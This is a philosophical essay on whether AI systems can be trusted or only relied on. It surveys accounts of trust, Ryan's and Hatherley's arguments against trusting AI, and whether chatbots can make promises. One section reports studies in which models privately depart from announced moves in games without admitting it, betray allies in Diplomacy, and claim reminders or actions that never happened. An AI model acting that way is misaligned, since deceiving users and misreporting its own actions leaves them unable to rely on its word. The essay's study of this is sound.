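# Whether AI systems can be trusted, and what human oversight must supply

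## How trusting a person differs from relying on a thing

Philosophers who study trust in artificial intelligence (AI) ask whether a person can trust an AI system or can only rely on it, as one relies on a bridge. Policymakers ask what developers and users must do before the public has good reason to depend on these systems. Both groups take most of their vocabulary from an older discussion of trust between people.

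Suppose a hospital uses a software tool that scores each computed tomography (CT) scan of the head for how likely it is to show bleeding. A radiologist reads the scan together with the tool's score and decides what to report. A senior radiologist audits the results. The patient, who may be unconscious, depends on the tool and both radiologists, as well as on the hospital that chose the tool and the company that built it.

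Can anyone here trust the tool, or can they only rely on it, as they rely on the scanner? And what must the people around the tool supply for the patient to be right to depend on its use? The answer to the first question depends on what trust between people is, and philosophers disagree about that.

### Reliance, trust and trustworthiness

To rely on a person, a thing or a process is to act on the supposition that it will behave in a certain way. A radiologist relies on her scanner when she books patients for morning scans, even if she isn't certain it will work. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Trust*, Carolyn McLeod quotes Richard Holton's remark that a person who relies on an event only has to "work around the supposition that it will" happen. She credits Sanford Goldberg with the further point that one can rely on something while doubting it, as a radiologist might if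 her only scanner had broken down twice last week.

Most philosophers think trust is reliance plus something more, to which Katherine Hawley gave the noncommittal name "extra factor". Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, illustrate the idea with a physician. Her patients rely on her competence because she went to medical school. They also expect her to act in their interest and avoid harming them, and this expectation places a moral demand on her that goes beyond medical knowledge.

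Trust is rarely total, so philosophers usually treat it as a relation with three places: A trusts B to do X. A patient can trust a radiologist to read a scan without having any view on whether she could fix a gearbox. Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), which underlies much of the present debate, uses a slightly different form, in which A trusts B with some valued thing C. Baier admits that a few cases fit this form awkwardly, since it can be hard to say what C is. But her version shows more clearly that trust involves discretion, because whoever looks after something for another person has to decide how to do so, often in circumstances neither foresaw. If a child sent to post a letter finds the mailbox sealed, his parent trusts him to bring the letter home rather than leave it on the ledge. This discretion has limits, and a babysitter who decides to paint the nursery purple acts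 in an untrustworthy way, even if he means well, because the parents put him in charge only of the child.

Leaving someone discretion means accepting risk, including the risk of harm that goes unnoticed. A negligent surgeon can pass off a bad result as an honest judgement that turned out badly. Monitoring can reduce this risk, but McLeod points out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that, past some threshold, the more one person monitors and constrains another, the less she trusts him. If a senior radiologist re-reads every scan before the report goes out, she relies on her own eyes and does not trust her colleague with the reading. Her checking may nevertheless give the patient better grounds for trusting the hospital.

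Trust is an attitude, while trustworthiness is the property that makes a person worth trusting, whether or not anyone trusts him. People can trust someone who is not trustworthy, as Durán and Pozzi show with the case of Zholia Alemi, who practised as a psychiatrist for over 20 years without any medical qualification. Her patients very likely trusted her. McLeod calls trust justified when it is rational, for instance because it rests on good evidence, and well-grounded when its target really is trustworthy. The patients' trust may well have been justified, since few people ask a psychiatrist in a clinic for proof of her degree, but it was not well-grounded. The opposite mistake is also common. Prejudice about race, gender or class can lower someone's perceived trustworthiness without making her any less trustworthy.

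Trust can be misplaced even when the doctor is good. In an example from the article *Trust in Medical Artificial Intelligence*, a patient follows an excellent physician's advice only because the physician is a distant friend of his sister-in-law. The treatment works, but a patient who trusts on that basis would also trust a charlatan with the same connections, and may eventually meet one.

Distrust is more than the absence of trust. Durán and Pozzi observe that a patient neither trusts nor distrusts her physician to repair her car, because car repair has nothing to do with his job. Distrust involves a moral criticism that a lack of trust does not. It also has the same three-part structure as trust. Following Russell Hardin, *Trust in Medical Artificial Intelligence* defines distrust as a disposition of X towards Y with regard to Z, based on X's assessment that Y is untrustworthy. A patient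 who has never heard of the CT tool therefore lacks trust in it but distrusts nobody. A radiologist who has seen the hospital's managers hide equipment faults has reason to distrust them, and does.

### Five accounts of the extra factor

For Baier, to trust someone is to depend on his good will, rather than on his habits, fears or other motives, and so to be open to ill will that one does not expect. She gives the example of a local shop where someone has poisoned food on the shelves. People still have to eat, so they may still buy there. They can rely on the shopkeeper's concern for his profits, or on the new security guard to deter poisoners, but they no longer rely on other people's good will towards them. Trust and plain reliance often mix. A customer can rely on the shopkeeper's wish for profit and also trust him to want her unharmed, at least as long as the two wishes do not conflict.

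Critics reply that believing in someone's good will is neither necessary nor sufficient for trusting them. People trust strangers without assuming the strangers feel anything for them. One can also expect a person to be reliably kind without trusting her, for instance because her kindness comes from values other than the ones that matter to the relationship. Unwelcome trust is also hard to explain in terms of good will, since someone who objects when an acquaintance starts to count on him is hardly objecting to her high opinion of his good will.

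Karen Jones revised the account in 1996 to deal with unwelcome trust. In her version, the truster is optimistic about the other person's good will and also expects her to be "favorably moved by the thought that [we are] counting on her". The dependence gives the trusted person a reason to act, which explains why trust can be a burden to her. Jones later dropped the good will requirement. If good will means friendly feeling, the requirement excludes too many cases of trust, but if it covers conscientiousness and every other decent motive, it means only that the trusted person has some positive motive.

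Hardin bases trustworthiness on self-interest, whereas Baier bases it on good will. According to Hardin's 2002 "encapsulated interest" account, a trustworthy person counts the truster's interests among his own because he wants to maintain their relationship. The account suits people who know little about each other except where their interests lie, such as a hospital and its suppliers. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, McLeod objects with the example of a sexist employer who treats the women who work for him reasonably well because he wants to keep them around for his sexual daydreams. Hardin's account makes him trustworthy, since he wants the relationship to last and serves most of the women's interests, but the women would deny that he is trustworthy if they knew his reason. A defender of Hardin could answer that the employer neglects one of their interests and is trustworthy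 only in the other matters, as one would expect if trust is a three-place relation. That answer is fair but incomplete, because it doesn't explain why the women, once they knew, would probably stop trusting him about their pay and hours as well.

Holton (1994) explains trust by the attitude of the person who trusts, so the person trusted can act from almost any motive. To trust someone, on this account, is to rely on them from a "participant stance", which means seeing them as someone towards whom gratitude and resentment make sense, and being ready to feel betrayed if they let you down.

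Hawley's account of trust also doesn't depend on motives. She holds that trusting someone to do something means believing he has a commitment to do it and relying on him to meet it. In her example, which appears in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, a man regularly brings too much lunch to work because he is bad at judging quantities, and a colleague gets used to eating what he leaves. If he brings less one day, she goes hungry but has no complaint against him. If he had promised to feed her, she would have one, though his motives might be the same.

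Commitment is meant broadly here. A person can acquire one through a role, without making a promise, as *Commitment in cases of trust and distrust* explains in a critique of Hawley that ends with a proposed repair. The radiologist has commitments to patients she has never met, whereas a shelf has none, though people rely on it too. On Hawley's account, to distrust someone is to believe that he has a commitment but not rely on him to meet it. In *How To Be Trustworthy*, a review of Hawley's 2019 book of the same title, Lewendon-Evans finds this interest in distrust, betrayal and non-reliance distinctive of Hawley's approach. The approach distinguishes an unreliable person from an untrustworthy one. The man with the lunches may become an unreliable source of sandwiches without becoming untrustworthy.

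All five accounts treat trust as a kind of reliance, though a few philosophers reject or question that premise. *Trust, Reliance and the Participant Stance* starts from the puzzle that reliance responds to practical reasons and trust does not. If a town has only one doctor, the townspeople have a reason to rely on her, but the lack of an alternative is no evidence that she deserves trust. Baier had similarly observed that most adults cannot accept the invitation "Trust me!" at will, and properly ask why they should. McLeod (2020), in *Notes to Trust*, discusses an apparent exception, in which someone decides to trust another person in order to make him more trustworthy. On the view that trust is not voluntary, even this truster needs some evidence, though it may be slight.

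Kelsall (2024) goes further and defends a commitment account of trust that doesn't involve reliance. He argues, among other things, that an account of trust as a form of reliance cannot explain how people come to trust again after a betrayal. If he is right, trust and reliance are separate but often occur together, and evidence that a machine is reliable would bear even less on whether anyone can trust it. The patient in the CT case relies on the tool and the doctors either way, so we still need to know what would make that reliance sensible, even while this dispute is unresolved.

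### Four hard cases

Immanuel Kant took his walk so regularly that his neighbours used him as a clock. If he had slept in one day, Baier writes, they might have been disappointed with him, but he would not have let them down. Four of the accounts support this for different reasons. The neighbours counted on Kant's habit rather than his good will (Baier), the thought that they relied on him did not motivate his walks (Jones), he did not walk to maintain his relations with them (Hardin), and he had never undertaken to be punctual (Hawley). On Holton's account, whether the neighbours trusted Kant depends on their attitude. A neighbour who was ready to feel betrayed by a late walk would count as trusting him, however foolish that may be. Holton describes what it is like to trust, and a further account is needed of when that attitude is fitting.

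Holton gives the example of a confidence trickster, who relies on his victim's good will to get her money but does not trust her. Reliance on good will is therefore not enough for trust. In 2012 Zac Cogley suggested adding the condition that the truster must believe the other person owes him good will, which the trickster does not believe. Holton can explain the case more simply by saying that the trickster may curse when the victim hangs up but is not ready to feel betrayed. The case is harder for Jones's 1996 account than it first appears, because a skilled trickster tells the victim that he has nobody else to turn to and expects her to be moved by the thought that he is counting on her.

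Hawley's account handles the trickster well as long as the victim has promised nothing. But suppose he gets her to promise the money by Friday. He now relies on her to keep her word, which looks like trust. It seems better to say that he relies on her mistaken belief that she has a commitment, since a promise won by fraud does not bind her and he knows it. This also explains why he would have no right to complain if she changed her mind. The alternative is to accept that he trusts her in this one matter while deserving no trust himself.

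A small child's trust in a parent raises a different difficulty, because the accounts require a truster to have fairly sophisticated thoughts. Baier regards infant trust as the seed of later forms, and she concludes that no account should require concepts or abilities that a child lacks. An infant cannot believe that her father has a commitment, and she has no expectations about how he will respond to knowing that she depends on him. It is also doubtful that she can feel betrayed rather than just distressed. Baier's own account handles this case best, because she thinks that infants ascribe good will to the powerful people around them from the start, and that this trust normally lasts until someone destroys it.

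Commitment explains a parent's responsibility to a child better than an interest in continuing the relationship does. Baier grants that a child can have good reason to count on her parents because they are proud of her or want to perpetuate the family name, and these motives are close to those in Hardin's account. But she also remarks that a parent who knows that he or the child will die within ten years has the same responsibility as any other parent. An interest in continuing a relationship should weaken as the relationship nears its end, but parental responsibility does not. An account of trust may therefore have two separate tasks, to describe the truster's state of mind and to explain what makes the trusted person worth trusting. Hawley's account does the second better than the first.

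Like the patient, the child cannot inspect the care she receives or easily go elsewhere. An unconscious patient has almost no power, and Baier holds that nobody can judge whether a form of trust is sensible and morally decent without looking at how much power each side has, both within the relationship and outside it.

Baier expressly allows for trust in the last case, the hospital, since the "persons" in her analysis may be artificial ones such as firms and nations. But a hospital does not feel good will, so on her account the good will would have to lie in the staff or in the rules they follow. Hardin's account applies more easily, because a hospital has an interest in its patients coming back. A hospital also takes on duties when it admits someone, so it seems to have commitments. Hawley was nevertheless sceptical about trust in groups. Bennett (2023) reports in *Trusting groups* that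 her main reason was that the distinction between trust and reliance does not apply to them. Bennett responds with an account of that distinction based on commitment. Durán and Pozzi expect little difficulty in extending trust from individuals to institutions such as the World Health Organization.

A variation on the CT case supports Bennett. Suppose the hospital tells patients that a senior radiologist audits the tool's results, but the audits stop when the radiologist retires and nobody replaces her. A patient is then harmed in a way that an audit would have prevented. The patient has a complaint against the hospital because it did not keep its commitment, but she may have none against any single employee, since each did what the rota required. If Hawley's scepticism is correct, the patient must place her trust in particular people inside the hospital, and the hospital would have to be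 able to tell her who they are.

### Why betrayal serves as the test

Philosophers use betrayal to distinguish trust from reliance. Disappointment requires only that events turn out worse than a person hoped, while betrayal requires that someone failed to do what the person was entitled to expect of them. Disappointment can still be the stronger feeling, as when rain ruins a wedding and a friend forgets a small promise. Durán and Pozzi observe that a person whose friend has given away a secret can rightly ask for an explanation or an apology. It would be out of place to ask a car for an apology or to expect loyalty from a lamp. The test is whether feeling betrayed would be appropriate, which a driver's swearing at a car does not establish.

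Betrayal is an imperfect test of trust. Parents sometimes lend a teenager the family car believing that he may well abuse their trust, but hoping that the gesture will make him more responsible. Philosophers call this therapeutic trust, and McLeod thinks that such parents are likely to be disappointed rather than betrayed if he does abuse it. Baier herself wrote only that the trusting can be "betrayed, or at least let down". A trusted person can also fail without betraying anyone. If a radiologist studies a scan carefully but misses a faint bleed, her patient may be entitled to an explanation without having reason to feel betrayed. The test should therefore ask whether the trusted person could fail in some way that would be a betrayal, as the radiologist would if she signed the report without opening the scan.

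The test also identifies trust without explaining why a feeling of betrayal would be fitting. The main competing explanations are good will and commitment. Commitment explains more of the trust in a hospital, because patients depend on strangers whose feelings towards them they never learn. Good will better describes the trust of infants and friends. The hard cases give little reason to think that a single factor separates trust from reliance in every case, though philosophers have mostly looked for one.

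Suppose the CT tool gives a low score to a scan that shows a bleed, and the patient is harmed. She could feel betrayed by a radiologist who signed without looking, by a hospital that let its audits lapse, or by a company that hid poor test results. It is harder to see what grounds she would have to feel betrayed by the tool. In a 2020 paper, Mark Ryan argues that AI systems are not something anyone can trust, while other philosophers define trust in ways that allow for trust in machines.

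### From philosophy to policy

The question entered European policy in 2019, when the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. The guidelines start from four principles (respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability) and set seven requirements: human agency and oversight, robustness and safety, privacy and proper data handling, transparency, fairness and non-discrimination, social and environmental well-being, and accountability. Human oversight is the assigned work of monitoring an AI system and intervening to reduce the harm it may do. In the CT case, the two radiologists have this job. *Trust in Medical Artificial Intelligence* credits the guidelines with moving trust to the centre of academic debate about the ethics of AI. The guidelines apply the word "trustworthy" to AI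 itself, a usage that many philosophers dispute.

The dispute concerns several kinds of system. A scoring tool, such as the CT tool, takes in a case and returns a number or a label, and a person decides what to do with it. A language model responds to a request with text, such as a summary of the patient's history for a busy doctor. An AI agent carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor, and a person may see only the result.

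## The argument that AI systems cannot be trusted

The European guidelines ask for trustworthiness from "all actors and processes" around an AI system, and they include the technology itself. Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, accepts this demand for the people and organisations that build and use AI but rejects it for the technology. His argument has four steps:

1. Trusting someone means relying on them and expecting them to act either out of goodwill or because a norm binds them.
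2. An AI system has no feelings, and so no goodwill. Nor can anyone hold it responsible for what it does, so no norm binds it.
3. On a "rational" account, trust is a prediction, and the motive of the trusted party does not matter. AI fits this account, but the account describes reliance.
4. People can therefore rely on AI but cannot trust it.

Ryan limits the claim to narrow AI, meaning systems built for specific tasks. The guidelines dealt with such systems, and in 2020 he considered more general AI speculative.

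### Ryan's five components

Ryan compares the rational account with two others. Affective accounts, such as those of Baier and Jones, base trust on goodwill, and normative accounts base it on what the trusted party ought to do. He divides the three accounts into five components and asks which components an AI system (B) can meet when a person (A) depends on it to do something (X).

| Component | Rational account | Affective account | Normative account | Does AI meet it? |
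|---|---|---|---|---|
| A is confident that B will do X | Required | Required | Required | Yes |
| A believes B is competent to do X | Required | Required | Required | Yes |
| A is vulnerable to B's actions | Required | Required | Required | Yes |
| A may feel betrayed if B fails | Not required | Required | Required | No |
| B has a suitable motive | Not required | Goodwill towards A | Commitment to the relationship with A | No |

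AI fairly easily meets the confidence, competence and vulnerability requirements for trust. Half of the 1,000 Americans in one survey were afraid of AI, but people once lacked confidence in trains and telephones too. Competence is mostly an engineering problem, as the progress of chess programs shows. People are also vulnerable to AI, which can harm even those who never chose to delegate anything to it.

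Ryan then argues that an AI system, like a computer, a lift or a dog, can disappoint people but cannot betray them. He also discusses Herman Tavani's story about a driverless car whose robot chauffeur refuses to run a red light, although Tavani's wife urgently needs a hospital. Tavani feels let down but admits that it would be unfair to accuse the robot of betrayal, because its programming left it no alternative. However, a human chauffeur who refused to run the light might not have betrayed Tavani either, so the story does not show what the robot lacks that a human has.

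The motive requirement is harder to meet. On the affective account, the trusted party must be moved by the thought that someone is counting on it, and Ryan argues that this takes conscious feeling. A programmer can make a system imitate concern, but nothing that happens matters to the system. On the normative account, the trusted party must understand what the other person expects and be free to judge whether meeting that expectation is right. For example, someone trusted with a friend's secret should call the police if the secret is that the friend has a kidnapped politician in his basement. The trusted party must also be a suitable target for blame if it fails without good reason.

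Ryan supports the last point by considering who should answer for an accident. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that nobody can fairly be held responsible for some actions of learning machines, because nobody has enough control over them. Ryan replies that it would be absurd for a carmaker to deny responsibility for a crash because its car made the decision. This is a good reply to Matthias, but it doesn't prove that the car bears no responsibility, since a surgeon and a hospital can both be responsible for one mistake. The case against blaming the car has to rest on its lack of understanding and freedom.

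### The argument in medicine

In *Limits of trust in medical AI*, Hatherley (2020) reached the same conclusion as Ryan about the systems that doctors use. His example of trust is a patient turning to the doctor who has treated their chronic pain for 15 years. Hatherley argues that an AI system cannot take the doctor's place in this relationship because it has no motivation of any kind. It therefore cannot be trusted even on Hardin's account, which requires only self-interest of the right sort. Hardin himself wrote that he "would not, in our usual sense, trust a fully programmed automaton".

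Hatherley also argues that trusting a doctor places an obligation on the doctor, but that an AI system cannot have one. If the system misses a diagnosis and the patient dies, people look to blame the designers, the supervising clinician or the hospital. He compares talk of trusting the system to talk of trusting the sun to rise.

Matthew DeCamp and Jon Tilburt had taken the same position in 2019, in the short article *Why we cannot trust artificial intelligence in medicine*. The view of trust behind such arguments is common in the medical literature, for instance in *Artificial intelligence and the ongoing need for empathy, compassion and trust*. A review from June 2026, *AI and Its Shifting Roles in the Therapeutic Relationship*, still holds that an AI tool can be reliable but not trustworthy.

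Hatherley's claim that trust creates obligations needs repair. He concedes that it does not always do so, for instance when someone asks a dermatologist to take out his wisdom teeth. But even in ordinary cases, the obligation seems to come before the trust. A radiologist's role gives her duties to an unconscious patient who has not yet trusted anybody. It would be better to say that trust is appropriate only towards someone who can have obligations, whether or not the trust creates them.

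This correction also helps answer an objection from sociology. Lancaster University's *Configuring ethical AI in healthcare* criticises the contrast between cold technology and warm human care, and observes that a patient in a doctor's office trusts the person with the stethoscope, not just any human. That is true, but the stethoscope matters because it shows who has taken on the duties of a doctor, which an actor wearing one would not have.

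Hatherley's practical worry is that patients will have to depend on something they cannot trust if AI becomes more accurate than doctors. While AI is just another instrument, patients can trust the doctor who interprets it, but once it outperforms her, she ought to defer to it. How much patients lose then depends on what the doctor still does. In the CT case, a radiologist who usually accepts the tool's score can still decide whether the tool reads that kind of scan well, explain the result and take responsibility for the report. If she gives up those tasks too, Hatherley's worry is justified.

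### What trust is for

Drawing on work by Karen Jones and Thomas Simpson, Al (2023) argues in *(E)-Trust and Its Function* that people developed the concepts of trust and trustworthiness to cope with the vulnerability that comes from depending on one another. When a person trusts someone, he signals that he is counting on her. If she is trustworthy, she treats this as an additional reason to do what he needs, which lowers his risk.

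Relying on a car does not make it less likely to break down, as Al explains in the blog post *Is it possible to trust Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*, and YouTube does not recommend better videos to people who trust its algorithm. Telling a friend that he has let someone down may change how he behaves next time, but blaming Google Maps does not change how it plans routes.

Al uses this account to answer three objections. The first is that some people feel trust towards AI. Al replies that this feeling can be misplaced, as it would have been for Kant's neighbours. The second is that people trust animals and institutions. Al agrees, but explains that both can respond to trust. A hospital whose staff were indifferent to patients' trust would not be trustworthy, even if its care were perfect. The third is that human trust is the wrong standard for a different kind of relationship. Al replies that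 trust between people shows what the concept is for, and that using the word for something else would lose that function.

Ryan lists dogs with lifts and computers as things people cannot trust, while Al thinks people can trust a dog if it responds to their trust. Al's condition is weaker than Ryan's, because a dog can meet it even though few people would hold a dog morally responsible. A machine might therefore meet Al's condition sooner than Ryan's.

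### Whether trust needs a motive

Ryan's first step sets too strict a condition for trust between people. A pedestrian trusts drivers to stop at a red light and rarely wonders whether they do it out of kindness or conscience. On Hawley's account, this is trust because the drivers have a commitment to stop and he relies on them to meet it. Even Ryan's normative account requires more, because the trusted party must act out of commitment to a relationship. But a radiologist has hardly any relationship with most of the people whose scans she reads. If we drop the requirement about motive and keep the one about commitment, we remove only the affective half of the argument against trusting AI. We still have to show that an AI system could have a commitment.

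Ryan thinks that if trust did not require a commitment either, only reliance would remain. He gives several reasons, most of them from Onora O'Neill. Judgements of reliability depend on past performance, yet former enemies sign peace treaties despite their records. Competent people with the same evidence should agree about how reliable someone is, but they may disagree about whether to trust her. The rational account would also allow women to trust an employer who treats them well only because he fears the law.

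None of these reasons is decisive. A government that signs a treaty may be predicting its enemy's conduct from the enemy's new incentives rather than its past behaviour. Two people with the same evidence may differ over trust because one has more to lose. The employer example will persuade mainly those who already believe that trust requires more than prediction.

The lack of a motive also does not show that people can only rely on AI systems, because trust could add something other than a motive to reliance. Mainz (2023), in *Medical AI*, argues against Hatherley that medical AI can be trusted under at least one philosophical account of trust between agents. Ferrario, Loi and Viganò (2020), in *Trust does not need to be human*, propose that trusting a medical AI means relying on it with little monitoring and control. An expert panel reached a related definition in *Finding Consensus on Trust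 in AI in Health Care* (2025), describing trust as giving an AI system discretionary power over a particular task.

These definitions capture a real difference between a doctor who checks every score and one who rarely does, so Ryan has not shown that every motive-free account of trust reduces to reliance. But they do not explain why anyone would be entitled to resent the system when it fails. The panel said that trust leaves people vulnerable to betrayal, yet its definition does not explain how a scoring tool could betray them. Ryan's narrower claim, that motive-free accounts leave out the kind of trust that makes betrayal possible, is better supported.

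### How much agency trust requires

Ryan and Hatherley both trace the problem to AI's lack of agency. Some authors describe this as the lack of a will. *I don't think people are ready to trust these algorithms*, a study of machine learning in the diagnosis of rare diseases, cites the view that "one can only trust things that have wills". Its authors share the worry of the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, a member of the European expert group, that calling technology trustworthy is a category mistake.

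Georg Starke and colleagues dispute this in a 2022 defence of trust in medical AI. They argue that an AI system carries intentions, in the sense that its designers' intentions show in how it works, and that this is enough for trust in it to make sense. Melvin Chen also defends applying the concept of trust to AI, as do Peter Lewis and Stephen Marsh. The most modest claim on this side is that AI has minimal agency. A system has minimal agency if it pursues a goal, chooses among possible actions and changes course when an action fails. The CT tool barely qualifies, but an AI agent that runs a program, finds an error and rewrites the code clearly does.

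The comparison with the sunrise fails for any system with minimal agency, because the sun does not change its course when something goes wrong. But minimal agency is not enough for commitment. A chess program chooses moves in pursuit of a goal and adjusts to its opponent, but it owes the opponent nothing. To have a commitment, an agent must be able to recognise that another person has a claim on it, take that claim into account, and answer for ignoring it. Designers' intentions do not give a system commitments of its own. If a company quietly tuned the CT tool to favour expensive follow-up scans, the tool would reflect the company's intention, and the patients' complaint would be against the company.

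### The harms of calling AI trustworthy

Ryan also thinks the phrase "trustworthy AI" is harmful because it undermines the value of trust between people, encourages people to treat AI as human, and diverts responsibility from those who develop and use AI. He ties the second harm to affective accounts of trust, which would imply that a machine cares about its users, and the third to normative accounts, which would treat the machine as something to blame.

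The third concern, accountability, is the most serious. *AI vs “AI”*, an article by Lewis, Marsh and Pitt, gives examples of excuses a company may use to avoid responsibility. It may sell a car that drives itself and then blame the driver for not paying attention, or say that the system has since learned things and is no longer under the company's control. Only the second excuse treats the system as an independent agent. The first blames a person, so a company could use it just as easily if it called its product "reliable AI". *Making Sense of the Conceptual Nonsense 'Trustworthy AI'* shares Ryan's concern about accountability but predicts that people will keep using the phrase "trustworthy AI".

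Whether the phrase has these effects is an empirical question, and Ryan offers no measurements. Even if it does, the harms would be reasons to avoid the word but would not show that trust in AI is impossible, because people can also misuse a true description.

### The words of a promise

Ryan and Al both wrote about narrow AI, which excludes many of the systems people now use. A single language model may write software, summarise medical records and plan a journey. An AI agent can work on a task for hours, say what it will do next and apologise when a user complains. Do these abilities give AI the commitments that Ryan said it could not have?

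Al's argument is more vulnerable to these changes. When a doctor tells a language model that she is counting on its summary to set a dose, her sentence becomes part of the model's input and can alter the output. A reproach can likewise alter the next answer. Unlike a car, the model therefore responds to expressions of trust. Al could reply that a trustworthy friend treats another person's dependence as a reason to act, even when nobody mentions it and doing so requires sacrifice. But that difference should show in behaviour over time, so it can be tested in each system, and Al's argument can no longer rule out all AI systems in advance.

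Promises are the best place to examine commitment. *So Close and Yet So Far* (Salice and Massin, 2025) compares two theorists of promising, Adolf Reinach and Margaret Gilbert. On both theories, every promise puts the promisor under an obligation, which weightier duties may override, and gives the other person a matching claim. If Laura promises to call Sam, he can demand the call and rebuke her if she doesn't make it, but a stranger cannot. If this is right, a language model that appears to make a promise either has an obligation or has produced the words of a promise without making one.

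Philosophers disagree about where the obligation to keep a promise comes from. The entry on promises in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sorts the theories into four main types, based on a special normative power, on conventions, on the expectations a promise creates, and on joint commitment. All four explain how someone comes to have an obligation, and they presuppose a party that can have one. This includes the theories based on conventions and expectations, which may seem to favour a chatbot because it can follow conventions of speech and create expectations.

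Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) show in *Empty Commitments* that a chatbot may lack even the ability to do what it promises. A chatbot that writes "I will remind you tomorrow" may have no scheduler and may not run again until the user sends another message. They gave 293 requests for this sort of help to four small open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. When the models had no tools and no information about their own set-up, 45.9% of the responses failed: 37.2% contained a promise that nothing could carry out, and 8.7% reported an action that had never happened. The automated checker tended to flag too many responses, but after allowing for its false alarms the failure rate was still at least 31.5%.

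The failure rate for a stronger model, GPT-6.1 Sol, was only 4.4%, mostly because the model said it couldn't do what the user wanted. This figure deserves some caution because the same model was also the judge. With a scheduler available, the small models could have kept many of their promises. They still didn't make the necessary tool call for 7.6% of the relevant promises, even after Tang and colleagues excluded replies that were really requests for more information.

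These failures are largely engineering problems, and a model that always used its scheduler would avoid them and deliver the user's reminder. But an alarm clock also goes off at the hour she set, and it has no obligation to wake her. A sincere promise requires the ability to carry it out, but having that ability is much less than being bound by a promise.

A similar point applies to credible commitments in game theory. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) gives the example of a system that is credibly committed to erasing any private information it receives. Such a commitment helps because others can count on the system to keep it. But an obligation can exist even where breaking it would be easy and profitable, which is when people most need to trust one another.

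AI models often break their word in games where they could profit by doing so. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, tested nine leading models in six standard games in which each player publicly announces a move and can then privately make a different one. The models departed from the announcement in about 56.6% of scenarios, and most of them did so without acknowledging it in the text they produced. Since the experiment covered every possible combination of announcements, this figure does not measure how often models break promises they would choose to make. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) reports "betrayal rates" ranging from 35.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 51.2% for Kimi K2 in Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and conquest. That game rewards deceit, so the rates may be a poor guide to conduct elsewhere.

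Both results are evidence against relying on what models say they will do. Neither shows that models have no commitments, since people who break promises still have obligations. Likewise, keeping every promise would not prove that a model had commitments.

### Who owes what a chatbot promises?

Some philosophers deny that language models perform speech acts such as promising. In *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts*, Tiehen argues that the models cannot learn causal relations, so they cannot understand other minds, and that they cannot promise anything without such understanding. Further experiments may show that the models can learn causal relations, which would undermine his argument. Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn give a reason that depends less on the models' abilities. On one view of assertion, a speaker must stand to lose something if she is wrong. People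 can mark a chatbot down for a false statement and even retrain it, but Butlin and Viebahn argue that this isn't bad for the chatbot, because it has no interests. The same reasoning seems to apply to promises.

Philip Nickel argues that either people or companies are responsible for artificial speech, or nobody is. Löhr, in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, accepts this for simple cases. If a customer orders chocolate through Amazon's Alexa and receives socks, Amazon owes her an apology. But he imagines a later Alexa that keeps learning in the user's home and fails to turn on the oven at six. The device isn't defective, since it comes with a warning that it will make mistakes while it learns. Löhr argues that Amazon therefore hasn't broken its word, and it seems that nobody else has either. In his view, we must either extend responsibility to the chatbot or accept that it never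 said anything, which would leave us unable to describe what it does.

The second option is better than Löhr allows. Tang and colleagues describe how a system produces a sentence in the form of a promise and the user forms an expectation, which the system may or may not be able to meet. This description doesn't require that the system owe the user anything. In Löhr's example, responsibility also depends heavily on what the company committed to. If Amazon had sold the device as ready to run an oven, the cold dinner would be Amazon's failure.

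Cousens raises a more everyday problem in *Large Language Models in Large Language Games*: if a language model may have written an email offering someone a job, has anybody made an offer? If a manager reads the draft and sends it, the answer is surely yes, because people can bind themselves with words they did not write. If software sends it without review, the answer depends on whether the employer authorised the software to make offers.

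Apologies raise the same difficulty as promises. According to *Beyond Bullshit*, a paper on chatbot apologies, chatbots say sorry because they echo what people say, and there are reasons to doubt that they are the kind of agent that can apologise. A user may want only a corrected answer, but she does not get what a person would give her by admitting a wrong and accepting that he had to make up for it.

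One could avoid these problems by redefining the terms. *A diagnostic hierarchy of epistemic betrayal in large language models* (Ryder, 2026) describes "epistemic betrayal" in terms of function and reliability, without reference to mental states or moral intent. This definition may help sort harmful behaviour, including deception that makes errors harder to correct. But it doesn't show that a user would be right to resent the model, which is the question betrayal raises in the debate about trust.

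### What remains of the argument

The version based on feelings is the weakest, because it depends on uncertain claims about machine consciousness and because an organisation such as a hospital can have commitments without having feelings. Al's version may hold for a navigation app, but it has to be checked again for each system that responds to what people tell it.

The version of the argument based on commitment holds for the systems of 2026. A hospital can owe a patient something because it took on a duty of care, its staff can recognise her claim, and it has money to compensate her. A language model can produce the words of a promise and, with the right tools, can often do what was promised. If it fails, it can correct the mistake, but it has no standing to answer for the loss and no assets of its own to cover it. This could change if AI systems came to have interests of their own, or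 if the law gave them duties and assets as it does for companies. Until then, people may have excellent reasons to rely on an AI system, but they cannot trust it in the sense that makes betrayal possible.

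## Accounts of trust that include machines

People say that they trust Google Maps to find the fastest route, or that they don't trust a robot vacuum to clean properly. Several philosophers take these remarks literally, though anyone who thinks that trust requires an agent with motives or commitments has to treat them as metaphors or mistakes. Viehoff (2023) observes in *Making Trust Safe for AI?* that the literal accounts still begin with reliance, but what they add to it does not always require the trusted thing to have a mind.

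### Trust as no longer checking

C. Thi Nguyen's 2022 account is the broadest. To trust something, in his view, is to rely on it with an "unquestioning attitude", which has two parts. A climber who trusts her rope is disposed to accept at once that it will hold, and to brush aside any doubts that occur to her halfway up. Nguyen thinks that people take the same attitude to colleagues, phones and the ground, and that it serves them well because they can do more when they treat parts of the world as parts of their own agency and stop thinking about them, as a violinist does with her bow.

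A machine presumably deserves this kind of trust if its user can safely stop thinking about it. That depends on how often it fails and how much harm a failure does before somebody notices. Distrust is the opposite attitude, a tendency to keep asking whether something will work even while using it.

Betrayal is harder for these accounts to explain. Viehoff suggests that a violinist whose bow fails during a concert feels more than disappointment, though probably less than betrayal. He argues on behalf of accounts like Nguyen's that an account of trust only has to preserve the element of surprise, the sudden reversal of something a person had stopped questioning. But surprise seems insufficient, because a climber is just as surprised when a falling stone cuts a sound rope, even though nobody has failed her.

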